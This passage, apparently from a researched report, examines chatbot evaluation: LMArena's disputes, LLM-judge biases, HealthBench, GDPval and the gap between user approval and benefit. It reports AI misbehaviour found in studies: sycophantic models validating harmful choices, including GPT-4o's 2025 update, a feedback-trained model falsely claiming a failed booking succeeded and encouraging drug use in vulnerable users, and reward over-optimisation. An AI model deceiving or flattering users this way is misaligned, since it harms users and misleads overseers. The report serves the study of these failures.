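Developers can learn from Arena as well as compete on it. A company that runs its own model sees every prompt Arena sends it, while a developer whose model runs on someone else's servers may get only a sample. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, received 29.7% combined. On some days, a single model from OpenAI or Google took part in as many as 34% of comparisons, compared with a high of 3.3% for a model from Reka, a small startup.

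LMArena replied that open models accounted for 40.9% of the comparisons and that its critics had left out popular ones such as Llama. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as open. Singh and colleagues counted fully open-source models, whose makers also share how they trained them, separately, at a further 8.9%. Adding the two groups gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. LMArena also said that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. That is reasonable for a website, but it gives the most data to the companies that are already ahead.

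Singh and colleagues tested whether Arena data help by training versions of a model on the same total amount of data, of which 0%, 30% or 70% came from Arena. The win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70%. Performance on other tasks improved little, which suggests that the gain came more from learning what this kind of test rewards than from general improvement.

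LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard is a different test from Arena. It has 500 fixed prompts, and a language model picks the winners. Singh and colleagues justify using it by citing its 98.6% correlation with Arena's results. But two tests can give similar results for most models and still differ on a model trained on data resembling one of the tests. The experiment makes it likely that training on Arena data improves a model's results on Arena, but it doesn't show by how much. Entering the trained models in Arena would measure this more directly.

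LMArena also rejected the accusation of favouritism. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many variants as the system could handle. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself since January 2025. However, a company with dozens of variants to test benefits more from this policy than a university group with one.

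### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, its policy as of October 2026, adopts some of them.

| What Singh and colleagues recommended | Arena's policy in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Developers still receive the scores of unreleased models privately |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Developers may test several variants, with no limit except the system's capacity |
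| Retire open and proprietary models at equal rates | No such rule; Arena may retire models that have newer versions or better and cheaper rivals |
| Choose pairs to reduce uncertainty, without favouring large companies | Public models typically have equal chances of appearing, with some adjustments; scoring corrects for uneven numbers |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

The last of these fixed a clear failing. Singh and colleagues had counted 205 models that Arena had effectively stopped showing, but Arena's official list of such models had 47.

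Arena also introduced its own safeguard against lucky scores. Under its May 2025 rules (LMArena, 2025), if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, the released model's score was provisional until the model had collected 2,000 new votes. Since September 2025, Arena has labelled every model tested anonymously by its developer before release "preliminary" until it has enough new votes. This deals well with luck if readers wait for the label to disappear. But Arena now lists some models after as few as 1,000 votes, when the standard error is still about 11 points.

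A developer that wants an early score must now confirm in writing that the model on Arena is identical to the one it will release. If it isn't, Arena removes the model. This rule would have caught the Maverick switch. It wouldn't stop a company from releasing a model tuned to please voters, and Arena still gives developers conversation data from their private tests to help them improve their models.

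### Whose preferences count

Arena's ranking reflects the preferences of whoever visits the site. Petrova and colleagues designed HUMAINE, a study of 23,404 people in the US and UK, as an alternative. They recruited people from chosen age, ethnic and political groups and weighted the results to match the two countries' populations. Each person had to send at least three messages to a pair of models before judging them, whereas an Arena visitor can vote after one. All three researchers work at Prolific, which supplied the participants. Prolific sells access to research participants, so it would benefit if developers decided that volunteers' votes weren't good enough.

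Age made the biggest difference to the rankings. In a ranking of 28 models, a model's place within an age group differed from its overall place by 2.8 on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral came second among British people aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those aged 55 and over, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older people. If Arena's visitors are mostly young, its ranking will favour models like Magistral.

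Some of this movement is noise, because many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable and a tiny change in score could move one of them several places. But every group supplied a similar number of comparisons, so noise should have affected age, politics and ethnicity about equally. It probably doesn't explain why the shifts for age were about twice as large.

Rankings also depended on what people were asked to judge. xAI's Grok 3 came second for reasoning and eighth for communication style. The 65% tie rate on trust, ethics and safety may partly reflect the topics people chose, because a conversation about holidays or recipes gives them little reason to doubt a model's ethics. To distinguish models on this measure, researchers would need conversations in which a model could plausibly do something untrustworthy, because more votes on everyday conversations wouldn't help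 much.

In November 2025, Arena added separate rankings for eight occupational fields, including medicine and law, and another for the 5.5% of prompts that it considers expert-level. These rankings divide votes by the content of the prompt, so the medical ranking can mix the preferences of doctors with those of worried patients.

### One person's ranking

*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked 20 models separately for each of 115 people who had voted at least 25 times in an early public dataset from Arena. It then compared each person's ranking with the overall one, using a correlation where 1 means the two orders are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

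Gârbacea and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.43 with Elo, which starts all models at the same score and updates the scores after every vote, but only 0.04 with Bradley–Terry. They conclude that the overall ranking is misleading for most users, and suggest that Bradley–Terry picks up individual preferences that Elo averages out.

This explanation is hard to accept because both figures come from the same votes. If people's preferences were unrelated to the overall ranking, there shouldn't have been a clear relationship using Elo either. Each person's Elo scores used only that person's votes, so other people's votes couldn't have moved them towards the overall ranking.

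A more likely explanation is that Bradley–Terry is unreliable with so few votes. If a model wins its only comparison, raising its score always improves the formula's fit, so the score has no upper limit. The top of a person's list can therefore fill up with models they have seen only once or twice. The University of Michigan's finding that Bradley–Terry needs evenly distributed comparisons supports this explanation.

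Even the Elo figure should be read with caution, because each person's ranking is based on few comparisons. The average person in the study wrote 59 prompts, enough for each of the 20 models to appear about six times. After six comparisons, the standard error of a model's win rate is about 20 percentage points, or roughly 140 Elo points. So even if all 115 people had exactly the same preferences, their rankings would differ a great deal.

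How much the rankings of people with identical preferences would differ depends on how far apart the models really are. If the models' true scores had a standard deviation of 140 points, these people's rankings would have an average correlation of about 0.7 with the overall ranking. If the standard deviation were 70 points, the correlation would be about 0.45, almost exactly what the study found. Gârbacea and colleagues tested whether the correlations differed from zero, but it would be more useful to compare them with those of simulated people who all agree and vote as often as the real ones did. The dataset dates from 2023, when the models on the site varied widely in quality, so some of the divergence probably reflects real differences in preference.

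The researchers also found evidence that people's preferences really differ by predicting each person's model scores from the topics and writing style of their prompts. For 18 people whose votes they had held back, the errors were 35% smaller for Elo scores and 12% smaller for Bradley–Terry scores than if they had assumed everyone had average preferences. This is what one would expect if a programmer and a novelist want different things from a chatbot. But the researchers chose the design of their prediction models by seeing which did best on those same 18 people, so they will have overestimated how well it predicts, just as a developer who publishes the best of 27 variants overestimates how good that variant is.

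### Agreement with other measures

Despite these problems, there is evidence that Arena's ranking is not arbitrary. Its founders reported early on that visitors' votes agreed well with those of expert raters. HUMAINE's participants, who were paid and came from a much more balanced sample, put Gemini 2.5 Pro first, the same model that led Arena when Maverick appeared. They also put it first on every quality they judged, including reasoning and trust. Two such different groups would be less likely to agree on the winner if votes depended mainly on length and emojis, although both could prefer the same style.

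Large gaps on the leaderboard are also much harder to explain away than small ones. Choosing the luckiest of many equally good variants might add 20 points, but it can't produce a lead of 200. Style might account for more, as Maverick's fall suggests, which is a good reason to check the style-adjusted scores too. When two models are 10 points apart, noise or the mix of visitors could easily have decided which is ahead.

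The most impressive figure, the 98.6% correlation with ArenaHard, is weaker evidence than it looks. ArenaHard's prompts resemble those on Arena, so the two tests share any quirks in what Arena's visitors ask. Its judge is a language model, which may have learned to score highly the same things that voters like. The correlation is good evidence that a machine can reproduce the visitors' ranking at much lower cost, but it doesn't show whether that ranking is right.

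## Automated judges: models that stand in for human raters

When an annotator compares two answers, her choice serves as a proxy for what would help the user. Developers who use an automated judge add a second proxy by replacing the person's choice with a language model's prediction of it. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on fitting AI to human values for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. Most of the papers used preferences as a proxy for values, and many used models in place of the people who hold those preferences.

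A pairwise judge reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one, as an Arena visitor does. The AlpacaEval benchmark uses such a judge on 805 fixed instructions. The tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer every instruction. The judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the average of these probabilities is the model's win rate.

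A rubric grader reads a single answer and checks it against a written list of criteria, such as "tells the user to seek emergency care". A simulated user replaces the person who talks to the chatbot. Developers give a model a description of someone and their goal, and the model plays that person in the conversation. Another model can then grade the transcript.

### What agreement with people can show

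Developers usually validate a judge by counting how often its verdicts match people's on the same items. In an influential early test, GPT-4 agreed with people on more than 80% of comparisons, about as often as people agreed with each other.

Suppose annotators compare 100 pairs of medical replies, each with one correct reply and one wrong one, and choose a confident wrong reply in 30 of them. A judge that copies the annotators perfectly scores 100% on agreement but picks the correct reply only 70% of the time. A developer who selects judges by agreement would prefer it to a judge that always picks the correct reply, which scores 70%. Annotators tend to favour assertive answers, so this could easily happen.

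Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges in March and April 2026. On MT-Bench, which records experts' preferences between chatbot answers, every judge agreed with people on 79% to 85% of comparisons. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, the judges scored 65% to 96%. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6 were less than two percentage points apart on MT-Bench but 29 points apart on JudgeBench. A developer who checked only agreement with preferences would hardly have noticed that one was far better at recognising correct answers.

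Norman and colleagues also argue that percentages overstate how well the judges agree with people, because 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance can't explain all of it, since 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78 if the three verdicts (A, B or tie) were equally common. The rest probably comes from ties, because the percentage leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. If so, the judges usually pick the same winner as people, but often pick a winner when people saw no difference.

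### Position, length, layout and self-preference

To measure position bias, Norman and colleagues showed each pair of answers in both orders and recorded how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8 for GPT-5.4 and 19 for Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba. Qwen was also the most repeatable of the judges tested for consistency, with a reliability of 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but high repeatability doesn't rule out bias, since a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable.

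*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found almost no position bias in five models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was off by 12.5 points in Norman and colleagues' study. The results may differ because Soumik showed judges two identical answers, which are easy to call a tie, while Norman and colleagues used real pairs.

Soumik also gave the judges pairs that should have been ties. In some, one answer was a padded version of the other, nearly three times as long. In others, both answers had the same content but one used markdown formatting. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each judge chose the longer or formatted answer than the other one.

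| Judge | Longer version | Markdown version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +40 | +76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +24 | +72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −12 | +68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +44 | +40 |
| GPT-4o | −4 | +10 |

Formatting might make an answer easier to read, so Soumik had two people judge 30 of the formatting pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every model judge except GPT-4o chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. The sample is small, but it suggests that model judges can exaggerate a mild human preference.

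The evidence conflicts on whether an answer's length affects automated judges' verdicts. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their 21 judges. But they used real answers, and a longer answer may be better or worse for other reasons. Soumik isolated length more cleanly by using padded pairs, and found that its effect depends heavily on the model.

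Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, is harder to measure, because a good model's answers may deserve to win. Researchers therefore look at cases where the judge's own answer was worse and count how often it chose that answer anyway. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out that these questions are also hard for the judge, so it may simply be guessing. They replaced the judge's bad answer with an equally bad one from another model and repeated the comparison.

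The judges often chose the other model's bad answer too. On average, this kind of uncertainty accounted for about 90% of the self-preference that earlier studies had measured. Some judges still showed a real bias. On AlpacaEval's questions, Google's Gemma 2 9B favoured its own inferior answers 23 percentage points more than it favoured other models'.

### Correcting AlpacaEval for length

AlpacaEval's designers did not at first correct for the automated judge's preference for longer answers, because people showed a similar preference. This proved to be a mistake once the benchmark became a public leaderboard. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo had a win rate of 22.9% against its own ordinary answers when it was told to be concise, and 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible.

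Their correction adds a length term to a formula for the judge's verdicts, much as Arena does for style. Another term accounts for some instructions suiting one model better than the other. The formula limits the length term, so each extra sentence matters less as the difference in length grows. After estimating the terms, Dubois and colleagues set the length difference to zero and recalculated the win rate. The result estimates how often the model would have won if both answers had been the same length.

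With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6%. One older version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, rose 20 places. Across 38 models, the correlation with Arena's ranking rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena's voters also preferred long answers at the time, so the higher correlation suggests that AlpacaEval had rewarded length even more than they did.

Developers could still exploit the corrected score. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving only the best ones whole. The formula attributed the cut answers' poor results to their length, and the win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting the length term's effect lowered it to 12.2%. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that asking a model for answers of different lengths could still move its corrected win rate between 23% and 29%.

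### HealthBench: criteria written by doctors

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 to test replies to health questions. The company worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. The doctors wrote 48,562 criteria for judging replies in the benchmark's 5,000 conversations. The conversations are simulated, and Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that OpenAI produced them partly with models and partly by having people try to expose weaknesses.

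Each criterion carries positive or negative points. GPT-4.1 decides whether a reply meets each one, and the score is the total divided by the maximum possible. For the man with the headache, a rubric might give 10 points for sending him to hospital at once, 4 for asking about a stiff neck and 2 for kind, plain language, and take away 8 for advising sleep. A blunt reply that only sends him to hospital would get 10 out of 16, or 63%. A kind, plain reply that tells him to sleep would get −6 out of 16. An annotator who preferred the kinder reply could have reversed that order, but here doctors set the points for kindness in advance.

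OpenAI checked the grader by comparing its decisions with those of doctors who had judged whether replies met particular criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed the doctors' 60,896 judgements of 29,511 cases. Doctors marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, so a grader that always answered "met" would look fairly accurate. OpenAI therefore used macro-F1, which scores the grader separately on met and unmet criteria and averages the two. Always answering "met" would score about 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, roughly the same as doctors scored when compared with each other.

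Later comparisons with the same doctors had mixed results. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports 0.698 for a different grader, Gemma 4 31B, against 0.672 for the doctors. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) reports 0.667 to 0.674 for several graders on 52 cases where the doctors reached 0.728. Individual doctors have their own opinions, so a grader may score higher than they do on this measure without having more medical knowledge, only because its judgements are closer to the typical doctor's.

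The doctors disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Borgohain and Mariathas found that very little of the variation in the doctors' verdicts came from some being stricter than others. The odds of disagreement were more than twice as high when the conversation lacked information or was ambiguously worded, but no higher when the medicine itself was uncertain. Clearer conversations might therefore reduce disagreement, though these problems explained only about 3% of the variation in it.

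A more serious limitation is that the check covers only 34 criteria that apply to many conversations, while most of the 48,562 criteria are specific to one conversation. *MeditronFO* found that Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on these specific criteria and that the gap differed between types of criterion, so no single adjustment could make the two graders' scores comparable. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) notes that on another health benchmark, changing the judge moved pass rates by 9 to 22 percentage points for three of four models. Rubrics don't remove self-preference either. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that one small Gemma model overestimated its own HealthBench score by nearly 11 points, while Llama models showed no strong such bias.

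### GDPval: an automated grader beside the experts

GDPval, another OpenAI benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), tests models on 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. The tasks are based on real work by professionals with an average of 14 years of experience, and a typical task takes an expert seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the models' work with a professional's, without being told which was which.

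Each comparison took more than an hour. With three attempts per task and three experts judging each attempt, testing one model requires 1,980 comparisons, or about a year of full-time expert work. OpenAI therefore built a grader from GPT-5 to predict the experts' choices.

The automated grader agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Picking winners at random would produce 50% agreement, so the grader's agreement with the experts was about three-quarters of the way from chance to the experts' agreement with each other.

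Agreement with experts was below that average when the grader judged the work of OpenAI's more capable models, which Patwardhan and colleagues connect to models favouring their own answers. Agreement was highest for weak models, whose work is easy to tell from a professional's. The grader is therefore least reliable for comparing OpenAI's best models with their rivals, which is probably the comparison most readers care about. It also couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, for reasons such as its lack of internet access. OpenAI still recommends expert comparison and doesn't consider the grader a full substitute.

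### Simulated users

Judges and graders of chatbots often need a conversation to assess. Real users are slow and expensive, so developers have models play them. Hathidara, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *MIRRORBENCH* that a model only told to act as a user tends to write long, overly cooperative messages. In the headache example, a cooperative simulated patient might mention the stiff neck that a real one leaves out.

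Hathidara and colleagues took 795 real conversations and had a model summarise each user's goal, tone and personality. Other models then played these users, and the team compared their messages with the originals. Even strong models differed systematically from people. Some sounded realistic to automated judges but used a noticeably different range of words. These judges were also models standing in for people, and their scores depended on which model did the judging.

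A simulation can still be useful if it ranks chatbots correctly. The earlier SimulatorArena project found that simulated users ranked chatbots much as people did on mathematics tutoring and document writing. But those tasks are narrow, and in medicine simulated patients failed to predict how real people would fare.

### Reweighting benchmarks to match preferences

Researchers can also use predicted preferences to change how much each question in an existing benchmark counts. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, used results from more than 4,000 models on about 21,000 questions. They learned a weight for each question, rather than counting all questions equally as is normal, so that models preferred by a reward model would get higher totals. They trained the weights with the same loss developers use to train reward models.

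They learned the weights on smaller models and tested them on larger ones. For models with more than 70 billion parameters, the ordinary benchmark average had a correlation of 0.15 with one reward model's helpfulness ranking, and reweighting raised this to 0.71. With a different helpfulness reward model, the correlation reached only 0.33, so the result depends a lot on which reward model's predictions the benchmark is supposed to match.

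Gutierrez and colleagues acknowledge that reward models are proxies for real-world usefulness and may not capture how much people's preferences vary. For honesty, they used a dataset of ratings by GPT-4, so the reweighted score predicts the output of a reward model that predicts GPT-4's ratings, which were meant to resemble human judgements. They also concede that anyone who already has a reliable target ranking may not need a new benchmark.

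Gan, Held and Yang (2026), in *Putting HUMANS first*, used real people instead, collecting 776 ratings from ten-minute conversations with voice assistants. Benchmark scores correlated at 0.85 with people's satisfaction, and reweighting a small selection of questions raised the correlation to 0.98. But they tested only seven models, so a true correlation anywhere between about 0.3 and 0.98 could plausibly produce a measured value of 0.85, which makes the improvement uncertain. Still, people's satisfaction is a much closer measure of what users think than a reward model's score.

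### What automated judges do well

Cost is the strongest argument for automated judges. Soumik's best configuration used Gemini 2.5 Flash at about a tenth of a cent per evaluation. The judge scored each answer on five criteria, reasoned step by step and repeated the comparison with the answers in reverse order, calling a tie if the two verdicts differed. Its verdicts matched people's slightly more often than Claude Sonnet 4's did with the same method, at about a fifteenth of the price. A developer who wants to compare hundreds of versions of a model during training has little alternative, and a judge with known biases may be good enough to decide which versions people should test.

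Automated judges are also more consistent than many annotators. In tests by Norman and colleagues, the judges' average reliability on repeated comparisons was 0.94 on MT-Bench and 0.91 on the harder JudgeBench. Fatigue doesn't affect them, and a developer can run the same judge on old and new models, provided the company that hosts it hasn't changed it.

Automated judges may also catch errors that people miss. The best judges chose the correct answer on about 96% of JudgeBench items, which include mathematics and code that many annotators couldn't check. Norman and colleagues didn't give people the same items, so this isn't a direct comparison. But the result fits the finding in *Style Over Substance* that rating accuracy separately helped models more reliably than it helped crowdworkers. Developers who want a judge to catch such errors should test it on questions with known answers, because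 a test of agreement with people would mark the judge wrong whenever it caught an error they had missed.

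## Approval and benefit: when people prefer answers that serve them badly

A user who clicks thumbs-up tells the developer that they liked an answer, but not whether they were better off for it. Approval is easy to collect because it takes one click. Benefit usually appears after the conversation, in places the developer can't see, such as a shop or a hospital.

Approval and benefit often go together. Someone who asks how to fix a spreadsheet formula and gets the right total by using the answer both likes the answer and benefits from it. But the man with the headache could like the dark-room reply and be harmed by following it. He could also resent a chatbot for telling him to go to hospital in the middle of the night, even if that advice saved his life.

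### Two chatbots with the same rating

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested two chatbots on 200 people in an imaginary online shop. Participants had to buy something that met a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot could see which products met it. One chatbot was trained on ratings that a simulated customer gave straight after each conversation, and the other on ratings that the customer gave after finding out more about the purchase.

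| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |
| Average value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The last row gives −1 for a product that missed the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for meeting the requirement at the lowest price. On average, people who used the first chatbot would have scored higher by buying nothing.

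With about 100 people per chatbot, the difference between 3.74 and 3.69 could easily be due to chance. A developer who saw only the first row would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot. The participants weren't spending their own money, and Liang and colleagues designed the shop so that customers couldn't check what they were told. So the experiment shows that approval can fail completely to reflect benefit, but not how often this happens.

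### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April), the company described the model's answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a more detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May), it said that the model had gone beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions".

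OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals. The update combined changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy down. It also believes the clicks probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment and published no measurements, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem came from the clicks.

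Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual tests of the model's personality and of abilities such as mathematics and coding. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The company also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' reaction more weight than the testers' unease and released the update.

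The user trial was poorly suited to catching this problem. It measured thumbs-up clicks, which the update had trained the model to earn, along with which answers people chose and how much they used the model.

OpenAI spent the weekend after the release monitoring how people used the model and what they said about it, and by Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. User feedback therefore also helped OpenAI find the problem.

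The company then said it would test for sycophancy before each release, and that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch even if user trials went well and the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early. In its first account, the company promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, but flattery is probably a less reliable way of earning it.

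### What flattering advice does to people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often chatbots take the user's side and what happens when they do. They report that chatbots affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, across 11 models. The Decoder describes a case in which someone asked whether it was all right to leave rubbish hanging on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

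The 49% seems to be a difference in percentage points rather than a relative increase. It covers three sets of prompts, including 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong. The models' approval rate for those posts was 51%, but the human rate was zero by design, so a relative increase can't be calculated. On ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. These rates exclude answers that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly criticised the action, which made up about 70% of a typical model's answers to the advice questions.

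The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. Their 2025 preprint reported two of them, with 1,604 people. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people each recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. For half of them, the chatbot endorsed what they had done about as often as commercial models do, and for the other half it disapproved.

People in the first group felt 25% more in the right than those in the second and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the answers 9% higher, trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. The effects on people's judgement were larger in the two experiments with imagined conflicts. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50%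 of those who had received endorsement.

A warmer or more mechanical writing style made no difference to participants' judgements of the conflict, and neither did telling them that a person had written the reply. They trusted the reply more when told it came from a person, but its endorsement influenced them just as much when they were told it came from an AI.

Less willingness to apologise is a harm only if the person owes an apology. That is reasonable to assume for the imagined conflicts, which came from posts that Reddit users had condemned. It is harder to assume in the live experiment, because the researchers heard only one side and had deliberately asked about ambiguous situations. They also measured what people intended straight after the chat, not what they later did. Other evidence suggests that people act on chatbots' advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a study in which people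 talked to a chatbot for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships.

The experiments also had no group that decided without a chatbot. The flattering chatbot may have made people more stubborn, or it may have had no effect while the critical one made them more apologetic.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people a selection from 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and then some discussed the decision with a chatbot while a comparison group did not. The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Yet among people who started out leaning in opposite directions, those who used the chatbot ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who didn't. On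 questions with a correct answer, the chatbot also made people slightly more accurate. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people learn something from the advice and allow for the flattery. When the researchers told the chatbot to be even more sycophantic, the benefit shrank, but participants still ended up no further apart than people who had decided alone. Participants found this version less useful and less enjoyable.

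This last result differs from Cheng and colleagues' finding that people preferred the flattering chatbot, perhaps because Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared ordinary with extra flattery. People may prefer some support to criticism and still dislike excessive flattery. The subject probably matters too, because someone who has misjudged a stock price has less pride at stake than someone who has quarrelled with their sister. The two studies suggest that flattery does most damage when people ask whether they have behaved well.

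### Ratings of real conversations

Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have compared users' ratings with signs of harm in real conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in December 2025. They classed a conversation as having "disempowerment potential" if it could leave the user with false beliefs, or if the user let the chatbot make moral judgements or personal decisions for them.

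Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, such as Claude confirming a user's belief in a plot against them, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, that would still be 76,000 cases daily. Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1% of those about software.

The team then classified more than 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment were more likely than average to get a thumbs-up. So were conversations in which users appeared to have actually adopted false beliefs. But the thumbs-up rate was well below average when users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then feeling that "it wasn't me".

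A natural explanation is that ratings record the harms people notice. Someone who regrets sending a text message knows something went wrong, while someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy thinks the chatbot helped them see the truth. But the contrast is partly a result of the method, because the researchers often identified harms like the text message by looking for expressions of regret.

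The comparison also can't show that users preferred the harmful answers to better ones, because nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. People who confide in a chatbot may give higher ratings in general. But the ratings weren't lower for these conversations, as we would expect if users had generally disliked them.

### Training on hearts and thumbs

Clicks from users are free and plentiful, and they come from the people the product is meant to serve. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested them as a training signal at Meta. They trained a reward model to predict whether a user of Meta's chatbot would react to a message with a heart. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week later. They then trained versions of Llama on a mixture of this reward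 and two others, for helpfulness and safety.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The most heavily trained version therefore began saying goodbye to people who hadn't finished talking, an example of reward over-optimisation. Both trained versions became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions, which could be harmful when a patient has left out a symptom. The reward model for hearts also sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores, because users seldom give a heart after a refusal.

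The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, from about 1,000 hearts per million messages to 1,280. The helpfulness score was another reward model's prediction of what annotators would prefer, so the experiment shows a conflict between two kinds of approval. Han and colleagues didn't measure whether users of any version were better off.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users to study more harmful possibilities in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and got an error message that the user couldn't see. Users gave bad ratings when the model admitted the failure, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through. In another, users talked about temptations such as drugs, and some gave the chatbot good ratings when it encouraged them. Even when only 2% of users did this, the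 model learned to recognise and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

A developer who sampled conversations at random could easily miss a problem that affects one user in fifty, and standard tests for sycophancy often missed it. However, Williams and colleagues chose which simulated users would reward bad advice and wrote hints about those users' gullibility into the conversations. The results show what training on clicks could teach a model if some real users behave this way and reveal it in what they write.

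### The argument that preference training rewards flattery

The argument that training on human preferences makes models more sycophantic has four premises:

1. When a user says something false, annotators tend to prefer an answer that agrees to one that corrects the mistake.
2. A reward model trained on their choices gives agreeing answers higher scores.
3. Before this training, the model sometimes agrees and sometimes corrects.
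4. Training makes higher-scoring answers more likely.

If all four are true, training will make the model agree with false statements more often. Even a small bias can have a large effect. Suppose annotators choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time, so the Bradley–Terry model scores it 0.2 higher than the alternative. If the penalty for drifting from the starting model has a weight of 0.1, full training multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. A model that agreed 20% of the time would then agree 65% of the time. One that agreed only 1% of the time would reach about 7%, so models are safer on subjects where they already rarely agree with false statements.

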